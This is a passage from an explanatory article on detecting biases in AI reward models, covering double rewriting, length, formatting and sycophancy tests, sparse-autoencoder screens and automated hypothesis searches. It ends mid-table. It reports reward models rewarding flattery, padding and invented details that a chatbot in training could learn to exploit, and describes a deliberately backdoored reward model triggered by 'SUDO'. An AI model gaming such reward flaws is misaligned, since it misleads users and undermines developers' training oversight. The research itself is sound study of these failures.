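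In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) built a test case in which they could be fairly sure of the right result. They added typing errors to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. A reward model's score should depend on the errors but not on the first letter. They then asked the language model GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse. One misspelled review scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling without being asked, which made the opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

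Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the corrected review so that it began with a vowel again, and this third version also scored −5.6. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that lacks it. For an answer that starts out with the attribute, the two estimates are

$$\text{single: } r(y) - r(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) = -7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$$

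$$\text{double: } r(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) = -5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$$

The double estimate compares two texts that GPT-4o has rewritten, so its spelling corrections affect both and cancel out. When Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, the single estimate moved further from zero, while the double estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

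The side effects of rewriting cancel only if they are the same in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. Spelling corrections fit the first condition well, but the missing full stop may not. If shortening an answer drops the full stop and lengthening the answer restores it, the error depends on the direction of the rewrite, and double rewriting doesn't remove it.

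Another remedy is to design pairs that need little or no rewriting. An analyst can put a fixed phrase in front of an answer, or delete its formatting symbols and keep every word. An analyst can also keep the answer and change the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which a Skywork reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt contained white or male details instead of the alternatives. An equal bonus for every answer to a prompt would not affect training that compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also favoured content tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, which would teach a chatbot to answer different groups differently.

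### Length

The best-known hunch is that reward models favour longer answers. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found a much larger length effect when they compared existing long and short answers than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing existing answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and close to the best available. They used school maths problems, which have a right answer, so nobody had to judge which solution was better. For each problem they took a wrong solution and a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average). They then had a language model pad the correct solution to about 477 words, and checked how often the original and padded versions each scored higher than the wrong solution. The table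 also includes their tests of hedging and agreement with the user.

| Reward model | Correct solution wins, concise | Correct solution wins, padded | Penalty for hedging (percentage points) | Favours the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
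| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance on concise solutions and gave padded ones a large advantage. The four newer models had the opposite flaw, and padding made them choose the wrong solution more often. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The language model that padded the solutions may also have made them clumsier, and this test can't separate the effect of clumsiness from that of length.

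A simple correlation can mislead, as the AllenAI model shows. The model's scores on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.37), perhaps because longer answers there often contain more content. But padding a correct solution cut the solution's win rate by 25 points.

### Formatting and flattery

Formatting has a large effect on which answers reward models prefer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, ran six reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of right and wrong answers written in several styles. The models picked the right answer 74% of the time on average when both answers had the same formatting, but only 46% of the time when the wrong answer had richer formatting.

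But people like structure too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double-rewritten pairs to test five attributes, with three human votes on each of 100 pairs per attribute. The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, annotators had picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. The clearest flaws in this study were less famous ones involving jargon and vague claims, on which the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

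The same study found that reward models chose the flattering version somewhat less often than people did. Its questions expressed an opinion, and agreeing with an opinion is partly a matter of taste. Fein and colleagues used factual questions whose answers the reward models already ranked correctly, and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. This is easier to call a flaw, because the favoured answer is factually wrong.

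### Confidence, answer order and style

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Across four sets of questions, hedged correct answers lost to plainly stated wrong ones much more often, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. The 2024 screen had found a penalty on "I don't know" in a different reward model, so testing a hunch and running a screen have revealed much the same weakness.

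An analyst needs human judges to test whether a reward model wrongly penalises hedging. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which language models acting as judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. A language model judge with this bias could make the reward model's penalty seem justified.

Fein and colleagues also report two biases that were new for reward models. One is a sensitivity to the order of answers. They listed the possible answers in the prompt and moved the correct one from first place to last. On maths questions, this changed accuracy by 4 to 37 points, depending on the model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it changed the four newer models' accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first. The hunch came from earlier research that found a similar bias in chatbots.

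The other new bias concerns writing style. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical 4,800 existing answers were of that model compared with the other nine, then correlated this with the reward scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, though every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it doesn't use edited pairs. If one family of language models writes better answers, its style will correlate with higher scores even if the reward models aren't biased toward that style.

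### Testing a hunch inside the model

An analyst can use the same pairs to look for a suspected bias in the reward model's internal activity. The analyst finds what changes in that activity between the two versions in each pair, removes it, and checks whether the bias shrinks.

Fein and colleagues did this in the simplest way. They averaged the final layer's activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ of any new answer:

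$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. But the same method couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. The reward model therefore seems to use the same internal signal for both kinds of agreement.

SteerRM uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, the markup that produces bold type, headings and lists, then make plain copies by deleting only the markup. They used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the language model that the six reward models come from. They ranked the SAE features by how strongly and consistently each one responded to the markup. One feature they found was active on the double asterisks that mark bold type. They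 then switched off the ten highest-ranked features.

When the wrong answer had the richer formatting, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average. It fell by 5.1 points when the right answer did, since formatting no longer helped, and by 1.0 point when the formatting matched. Separating the activity into features clearly helped. When Sun and colleagues instead subtracted the whole average difference between Markdown and plain activity, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing.

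However, the ten features explain only part of the bias, since switching them off shrank the gap between matched formatting and the hardest case from 28 points to about 20. Passing a layer's activity through the SAE also changes the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points even with no features switched off, so some of the improvement may come from that step. In a smaller test of another hunch, adding polite phrases to the wrong answers cut one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the same procedure raised it to 66.0%.

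Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, started from seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They trained a small SAE-like network on the differences in activity between preferred and rejected answers, and reserved one entry for each attribute. The entry for length, for example, must track the difference in word count and change in the right direction when someone deliberately lengthens or shortens an answer. A spare entry absorbs the changes common to all rewrites, which is another way to deal with imperfect edits. The reserved entries had an average correlation of 0.55 with their attributes, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching entries in a version trained without this guidance.

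Liu and colleagues then adjusted the reward model's last layer to make it depend less on these attributes. For each new dataset, the method selects which attributes to correct without using data on which answers people preferred. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hardest part of RM-Bench and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, a set of tests for known biases. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, came on 1,000 real comparisons in which people had rejected the longer answer. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would get all of those right, so that gain is weak evidence of better judgement.

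The results of training chatbots are more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models using an original reward model and its corrected version. Both language models wrote shorter answers when trained with the corrected version, and a separate judge rated those answers less wordy and less sycophantic. Quality ratings rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 for one model and stayed level for the other.

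Correlation alone is a poorer guide to which parts of a reward model to change. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) selected the neurons whose activity correlated most with five style attributes and held them at their median values. This raised one reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 86.7% to 86.8%. Subtracting points for length instead raised it to 89.7%.

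### Will these findings go the way of the candidate genes?

Most of the individual effects seem reliable. In the maths test, padding changed the odds that a correct solution would win by a factor of 1.4 to 5.2, depending on the reward model. By comparison, the strongest genetic variant for depression changed the odds by a factor of 1.044. The samples are also large enough for effects of this size, since Fein and colleagues used between 738 and 13,542 test questions from each of their four main sources. Because investigators make the change themselves, they avoid most of the hidden differences between groups that troubled geneticists. Several teams have also found effects of formatting and expressed confidence with different pairs and models.

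General claims based on these effects are less secure. The claim that reward models favour long answers was true of DeBERTa but false of the four newer models in the same test. In Wang and colleagues' broad test of formatting, only bold type raised the score. People share much of the preference for lists. The published papers also don't show how many hunches analysts tried and dropped. Analysts with such a hunch are often right that an attribute affects some reward model's scores, but for each model they have to check again the direction and size of the effect and what people prefer.

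A bigger problem is that the list of hunches is short. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists length, sycophancy, reliance on keywords, and discrimination as the well-documented biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five attributes, Shinoda and colleagues also tested five, and Liu and colleagues tested seven. All four lists include length, and three include sycophancy. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) extends the list to 12 types of bias, twice as many as an earlier benchmark covered, but a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have more than 16,000 features.

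The short list also affects how researchers judge their own repairs. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a Skywork reward model with an added penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Length and confidence are related in the data, so when the penalty made length less rewarding, training increased confidence instead. A researcher who measured only length would have judged the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out this kind of substitution.

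Analysts do add to the list, but mostly by borrowing. Fein and colleagues, for example, took answer order from research on chatbots. *RewardExplainer* (2026) contrasts work that starts from predefined types of bias with more recent attempts to discover biases automatically. None of the lists above includes the triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found.

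## How does a broad screen of internal features work, and what has it found?

A broad screen searches for flaws without starting from a list of suspected ones. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) used one to find penalties for links and for "I don't know". The study was small and informal, but it reports its failures as well as its finds, which makes it a good example of how the method works.

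### How Riggs and Brinkmann screened a reward model

The reward model had been trained on Anthropic's public preference pairs. Brinkmann trained a separate SAE with about 32,000 features on each of six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20). The two researchers then scored both answers in about 155,000 of Anthropic's pairs and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest difference in score.

Ablating the features one at a time would take tens of thousands of passes over the data per layer. Riggs and Brinkmann therefore began with attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the features at once.

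Write $h_t$ for the layer's activity at token $t$, $z_{t,j}$ for how active feature $j$ is there, and $d_j$ for the feature's direction, the pattern of activity that it stands for. Switching the feature off subtracts $z_{t,j}\,d_j$ from the activity. If the score responded in a straight line, it would change by

$$\Delta r_j \approx -\sum_t z_{t,j}\; d_j^{\top}\,\nabla_{h_t} r$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h_t} r$ measures how fast the score rises as each number in $h_t$ increases. It is the same for every feature, so one backward pass through the network computes it for all 32,000. Each estimate then takes only a little multiplication.

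The estimate is inaccurate when the score is a curved function of the activation. Suppose a feature with activation $z$ adds $z^2/8$ points to the score, and $z = 4$ in some answer. Ablating it would take away 2 points. But the slope at $z = 4$ is 1, so attribution patching predicts a loss of 4 points. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope at several values between zero and the actual activation. With the slopes at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 0.625 and the predicted loss is 2.5 points.

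Riggs and Brinkmann used four such steps. They then ablated the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, to measure those effects exactly. This took about a hundredth as much compute as ablating all 32,000.

An exact value still doesn't show what a feature represents. To find out, the researchers read the passages where removing the feature changed the score most, guessed what those passages had in common, and wrote short new answers with and without that property. The screen therefore ended with the researchers testing hunches, much as a genome-wide study ends by testing its strongest signals in new people.

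### What the screen found and what it left unexplained

The table shows the features that looked interesting enough to test with new answers.

| Property of the answer | Effect on the score | Result of switching off the matching features |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a web address | Lowers it | A gap remained even with the five strongest features off |
| Contains "I don't know" | Lowers it | The score rose wherever the feature was active, but a gap remained |
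| Repeats earlier text | Lowers it, mostly for exact repeats | Two features together closed most of the gap |
| Adds "Thank you. No problem!" | Raises it | Four features accounted for the whole bonus in only two test answers |
| Admits being wrong and says the user is right | Raises it | Three features accounted for part of the bonus |
| Mentions films or famous people | Unconfirmed | Ablation changed the score, but no test answer reproduced the effect |

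Some of the scores are strange. In a test where "I don't know" was the intended reply, it scored −7.19, lower than both a "yo mama" joke and an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. Made-up web addresses also scored below the statement about Paris. Conceding an error raised the score on four questions, including one about the capital of France and one about who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*.

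The training data explain part of this. "I don't know" appears only in the preferred answer in 165 of Anthropic's pairs and only in the rejected answer in 230. The same reasoning that gave 1.55 points for links would give a penalty of log(230/165), or about 0.33 points, here. Ablating the feature raised one answer's score by much more, 1.23 points, although that was among the largest effects.

The bonus for "Thank you. No problem!" seems to have a different origin. Riggs believed, but hadn't checked, that the chatbot never used this phrase in the training data. If so, annotators couldn't have rewarded it directly, and the bonus is an accident of how the reward model scores unfamiliar text. A chatbot in training could still learn to exploit it.

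Riggs attributed much of this to an old model and inconsistent labels, and expected a better reward model not to make such crude errors. The model Riggs studied scored preferred answers only about one point higher than rejected ones on average. But Fein and colleagues found that much newer reward models also penalize hedging, so at least one of these flaws isn't limited to old models.

The last column of the table shows that Riggs and Brinkmann couldn't account for the full difference in score, even after a couple of hours of trying. They suspected that the features for films and famous people belonged to a larger group that responds to items in a list, but they didn't test this. Their test answers were all under 100 tokens long, so the effects may not carry over to longer conversations.

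### Ranking features by activity instead of effect

Shi and colleagues ranked features in a simpler way that needs no gradients. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety, and compared how active each feature was in the preferred and rejected answers. If $h_i^+$ is the total activity of feature $i$ over all the preferred answers and $h_i^-$ is its total over the rejected ones, the feature's score is

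$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ across all features. The constant stops rare features from dominating the ranking. Suppose $C$ is 100. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500, or 0.4. A feature with totals of 1 and 0 would score a perfect 1 without $C$, but scores 0.01 with it.

The ranking picked out features related to safety. GPT-4o gave much higher relevance ratings to the 100 top-ranked features than to 100 random ones. In a check on 500 features, its ratings exactly matched people's more than 80% of the time.

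It is less clear what the features do. The top-ranked feature scored 0.59, so it was more active in the preferred answers, which were presumably the safer ones in most pairs. Yet GPT-4o described it as marking content that engages in or promotes harm. Another feature was more active in rejected answers, although both GPT-4o and a person described it as about avoiding harm. These features may respond to the dangerous subject itself, which a refusal and a harmful answer often both mention.

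Shi and colleagues then used their 32 safety features to score how strongly each training pair taught safety, and flipped the labels of the top 5%. A one-billion-parameter reward model trained on the altered data got 71.8% on the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench, down from 92.3%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Flipping a random 5% of labels left safety accuracy at 92.8%. Improving the model was harder. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% when they removed random pairs.

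These experiments show that the features can identify which training pairs teach safety. Shi and colleagues tested only one feature's effect on the scores of an existing reward model, so the experiments don't show whether the other features affect scores too. Making that one feature five times as active raised the scores of 20 preferred answers in safety pairs by an average of 1.04 points, but raised those of 20 preferred answers in ordinary chat pairs by an average of only 0.02.

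A feature's activity can be a poor guide to its effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared activity and effect in four combinations of language model and sparse autoencoder. In one example, a model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature ranked first by statistical association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

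When an ablation had any effect, the gradient estimate used in attribution patching predicted its direction correctly 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. A regression on the features' activity was right only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. This is probably partly because the regression used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier.

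Guo and colleagues studied models that predict words, not rewards, but their argument applies to both. Ordinary answers can show which features tend to accompany a high score, but not how the score would respond if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. To find the features that drive reward, it is therefore better to rank them by estimated effect and then run real ablations.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the SAE into the reward model, so the features feed the score directly and their effects are easier to read. This requires training a new reward model, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to check an existing one.

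### Looking for the features behind unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) is about a particular kind of failure, in which a reward model ranks two answers correctly but reverses the order after a change that shouldn't matter. The researchers made three kinds of change:

- **Paraphrase:** GPT-4o reworded the parts of each answer with the most influence on the score, for up to 15 rounds, until the order flipped.
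- **Pattern injection:** The researchers added a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one.
- **Backdoor:** They put the word "SUDO" in the prompt of a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data to reverse its preferences at that word.

Paraphrasing flipped 41% of the pairs from Anthropic's dataset that a recent Skywork model had ranked correctly, and injection flipped 36%. The backdoor flipped 92.5% in the poisoned model. The first two figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers kept searching until a change worked or they ran out of attempts. The injected phrases are also a doubtful test, because a person might reasonably think less of an answer that comes with a warning that it is misleading.

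To find the features responsible, the researchers ranked all 16,384 by how much their average activity rose after the change and suppressed the 200 that rose most. They also tried suppressing 200 features chosen at random. The table shows how often each procedure restored the correct order in the poisoned model.

| Change | 200 top-ranked features suppressed | 200 random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
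| Backdoor | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Pattern injection | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The ranking clearly found features behind the backdoor and some behind the injected phrases, but for paraphrases it was no better than picking features at random. Random features restored the original order in about a third of the paraphrased pairs, perhaps because the rewording stopped as soon as the order flipped. That would leave many margins so small that almost any disturbance could flip the order back.

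The researchers also trained a classifier to tell changed pairs from originals by their features. On Anthropic's data, it was right more than 90% of the time for all four reward models. When it used the raw activity instead, it did little better than chance on paraphrases. Some of the success with features may have come from recognising GPT-4o's style, since accuracy on paraphrases for the Skywork model fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote them instead.

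This method ranks every feature, but the researchers had to choose in advance which kinds of change to make. In that respect, it is closer to Sun and colleagues' search for formatting features than to a screen with no prior guess.

### Screening the preference data

Movva and colleagues screened the human choices that reward models learn from. Their method does not involve looking inside a reward model, so it can identify patterns that a reward model is likely to learn, but it can't show whether a particular model has learned them.

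The researchers took seven public datasets of paired answers and removed questions with objectively correct answers. They ran each answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each pair, they subtracted one answer's list from the other's, then trained a separate SAE on the differences in each dataset. Each SAE had only 32 features, about four of them active on a typical pair. Larger SAEs produced overlapping features that were harder to interpret, and they hardly improved predictions.

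GPT-5 then read five pairs in which a feature was very active and described how the answers differed. To check the description, Movva and colleagues had a smaller model use it to label 300 other pairs. They kept the feature only if these labels correlated significantly with the feature's actual activity (p < 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction).

Finally, they estimated how each feature was related to people's choices with the regression

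$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell\big)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activity on the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are numbers fitted to the data. If people prefer long answers, any feature that tends to appear in long answers will look popular. Including $\ell$ removes most of this effect, so $\beta_j$ shows how choices vary with the feature when the difference in length stays the same.

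The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well all the features together predict people's choices. It is the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a random pair in which people chose answer *A* than to a random pair in which they chose *B*. Guessing gives 0.5. The features reached 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained for the purpose reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

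Across five datasets, 47 features significantly predicted choices. Three outside machine learning researchers rated all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the four features active for the pair being compared, while 33.3% matched at least one of four random inactive features.

Some of the features had large effects:

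| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's pairs) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
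| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The first row comes from the dataset that trained Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model. Screens of the labels and of the model's internals both point to a penalty on uncertainty, which the model probably learned from the labels.

The sustainability result shows how reasonable choices by annotators could produce a flaw in a reward model. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the result. The examples suggest that they rejected answers that brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where the subject is relevant, although Movva and colleagues didn't test a reward model for this.

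Movva and colleagues tested whether votes against refusals had caused a flaw in a reward model. Many of the refused requests in LMArena were toxic, and people tended to vote for the answer that complied. A reward model trained on these votes chose the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in its other skills. This is strong evidence that the voting pattern had caused the low safety accuracy.

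Correlation is enough for screening data, because a reward model can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, whatever the annotators' reasons were. But a screen of the labels would probably miss a flaw such as the bonus for "Thank you. No problem!", which has no obvious source in the data.

The labels also show where people disagree about what counts as a flaw. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes such datasets may train a reward model on contradictory preferences.

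### What a screen cannot see

A screen of internal features covers only the layers that have a good SAE. Riggs and Brinkmann covered six layers, and their SAEs for the later ones reproduced the activity less accurately and had less interpretable features. Sun and colleagues took their SAEs from the underlying language model. These worked well in layers 0 to 9, but their errors grew by orders of magnitude after that, probably because reward training had changed the later layers more.

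Most of the formatting features that Sun and colleagues found were in layers 1 to 3. But they searched only layers 0 to 9, so they would have missed any in later layers, where a flaw created by reward training might well be.

Borrowed SAEs let researchers use one list of features for several reward models, but a feature's effect can differ greatly between models. Sun and colleagues chose formatting features using a Skywork model and switched them off in another model, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% when the wrong answer had richer formatting but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the right answer did, so switching off the features removed much more than a bias.

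Ranking features one at a time also works badly when several of them share a concept. If five features each contribute 0.2 points to a one-point penalty on links, all five will rank below a single feature with an effect of 0.3 points, although the full penalty on links is more than three times as large. Riggs and Brinkmann had this problem with a penalty on repeated text. The first feature they found explained only part of it, and the second responded to punctuation after the repeated words. Two SAEs trained on the same model may also divide a concept differently.

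A broad screen can easily miss rare properties. Attribution patching gives an estimated effect of exactly zero for any feature that is never active in the sample, however strongly that feature would affect the score elsewhere. If a property occurs in one answer in 10,000, a random sample of 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of containing no example of it.

The "SUDO" backdoor is an extreme case. The researchers found its features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which required knowing the trigger. Triple spaces between words are probably also rare enough in ordinary answers to escape a screen.

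A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves out part of the reward model's activity. It is trained to reproduce the activity as a whole, so it can drop a faint pattern that has a large effect on the score. The SAEs that Sun and colleagues used shifted scores by at least 0.65 points on their own, more than the 0.41-point bonus for triple spaces. A flaw as large as that bonus could therefore lie entirely in what the SAE leaves out.

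Embeddings have similar gaps. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct.

Riggs and Brinkmann suggested training SAEs to preserve the reward as well as the activity. *RewardExplainer* instead learns its explanations from how the score changes when answers are edited, so it doesn't depend on what an SAE represents.

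## Can language models write the hunches and so widen the search?

In the mixed approach, a language model reads scored answers and writes hunches, each of which then goes through the same test as an analyst's hunch. This needs no access to the reward model's internals, and every hunch comes as a description that a person can read.

Wang and colleagues, whose early attempt to find flaws through SAE features was less fruitful, used this approach to search Skywork-V2-8B.

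### From 20 topics to 17 candidates

They began by writing 20 topics, such as Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests for the chatbot's opinion on politics. They searched each topic separately because a reward model may favour an attribute on one subject only, as this one did with lists in how-to guides. For each topic, one language model invented concrete situations and another wrote several user prompts for each situation. The search then went as follows:

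1. Six open language models, with one billion to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
2. A language model read several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposed attributes. The researchers had reversed the scores, so the reward model's favourites looked like the worst answers, and they asked what the low scorers had in common. This was meant to steer the proposals towards undesirable attributes.
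3. A language model grouped about 256 proposals by meaning, and 64 went forward.
4. GPT-5-mini edited answers to add each attribute. The researchers then measured $R(A)$, the average change in the reward model's score, and $J(A)$, the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the answer with the attribute.
5. The 16 most promising attributes survived, and a language model wrote four variations of each, which went back to step 4.

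After five rounds of measurement, ten candidates remained. Each topic therefore involved 64 original attributes and four batches of 64 variations, or 320 in all. Over 20 topics, that makes 6,400 hypotheses, far more than an analyst would list.

Choosing the most promising attributes in step 5 is complicated because the search has two goals, a high $R(A)$ and a low $J(A)$. In one round, extra spacing between words had a reward effect of +0.91 and a judge win rate of 0.22. In the next, triple spaces had a reward effect of +0.41 and a win rate of 0.03. Neither is better on both goals, since extra spacing had the higher reward effect but triple spaces had the lower win rate. The researchers favoured candidates that no other candidate beat on both goals, a set known as the Pareto frontier. When they needed more, they removed that set and took the frontier of what was left.

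The researchers then tested the ten finalists from each topic on new prompts. Until then, they had used only GPT-5-mini to edit the answers, to save money. They now added Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, since three models from different companies are less likely to share side effects. To pass, a candidate needed a positive reward effect and a judge win rate below 0.5, both with p-values below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, which for ten candidates meant below 0.005 before correction. The researchers then merged duplicates and kept only attributes that people would find undesirable. This left 17 candidates from seven topics and none from the other 13.

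### Which candidates held up

The researchers measured the 17 candidates again on a third set of prompts, not used in the search. This time they required each effect to appear with at least two of the three editing models. For each candidate, they doubled the middle of the three p-values, then multiplied it by 17 to correct for the number of candidates. The result had to be below 0.01, so the middle p-value had to be below about 0.0003.

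Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges below cover the three editing models.

| Topic | Attribute | Change in score | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official, without a source | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| The chatbot's consciousness | Explains technical terms in brackets | +1.47 to +2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| The chatbot's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
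| Political opinions | Opens by declaring itself objective and unbiased | +1.16 to +1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Calls vigilance responsible skepticism | +0.24 to +1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages the user to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
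| Unethical requests | Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Unethical requests | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

Of the seven that failed, three failed only with the judge, two only with the reward model and two with both. For example, ending a response with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points with every editing model but made no difference to the judge's preference, so it drives reward but is not a flaw by this definition.

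Two of the ten successes are doubtful. When Claude added encouragement to gather evidence, the reward model's score rose by 2.08 points, but the judge slightly preferred those versions too. When Grok added it, the judge rated the result much worse, but the reward model's score didn't rise. Only GPT-5-mini's edits produced a clear disagreement between the reward model and the judge. The attribute still passed because the test required the reward model's result to hold for two editing models and the judge's result to hold for two, but they didn't have to be the same two. The other doubtful attribute, mistakes that get people caught, passed in the same way. The remaining eight show the disagreement with at least two editing models.

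The search may also have adapted to GPT-5-mini's way of editing. Of the three editing models, GPT-5-mini produced the largest reward effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. The most extreme case was long bullet points in answers about TikTok videos, which raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini wrote them but by 0.27 and 0.99 when the others did. GPT-5-mini may make heavier edits, but five rounds of selection with one editor would also favour attributes that score well only when that model makes the edits, much as first reports in genetics tend to overstate effects.

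The reward model may also be giving higher scores to any addition to a bare refusal, in which case several entries in the table reflect a single effect. Wang and colleagues print nine examples for three of the attributes: the unsourced quotation, the advice about distress and the mistakes that get people caught. In eight of the nine, the original answer is a refusal or a statement that the chatbot can't verify something, often a single sentence. One is "I can't help with that," and adding a sentence about mental health professionals more than triples its length. A control edit that added a neutral sentence of the same length would show whether the content of the addition matters.

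A language model's description can also be too narrow. After seeing the result for unsourced quotations, which the language model had suggested, the researchers suspected a wider preference for invented detail. They wrote their own attribute, "specific and subtly false information about the made-up event", and fixed the wording before they saw any test results. It raised the score by 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotations did, with a judge win rate of 0.16.

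### How a typing error led to triple spaces

The search can find flaws that few analysts would have listed, such as the triple-space flaw. After seeing the typing error in one sampled answer, the language model first proposed spelling mistakes, and the search then reached triple spaces through variations on that idea.

| Round | Attribute | Change in score | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
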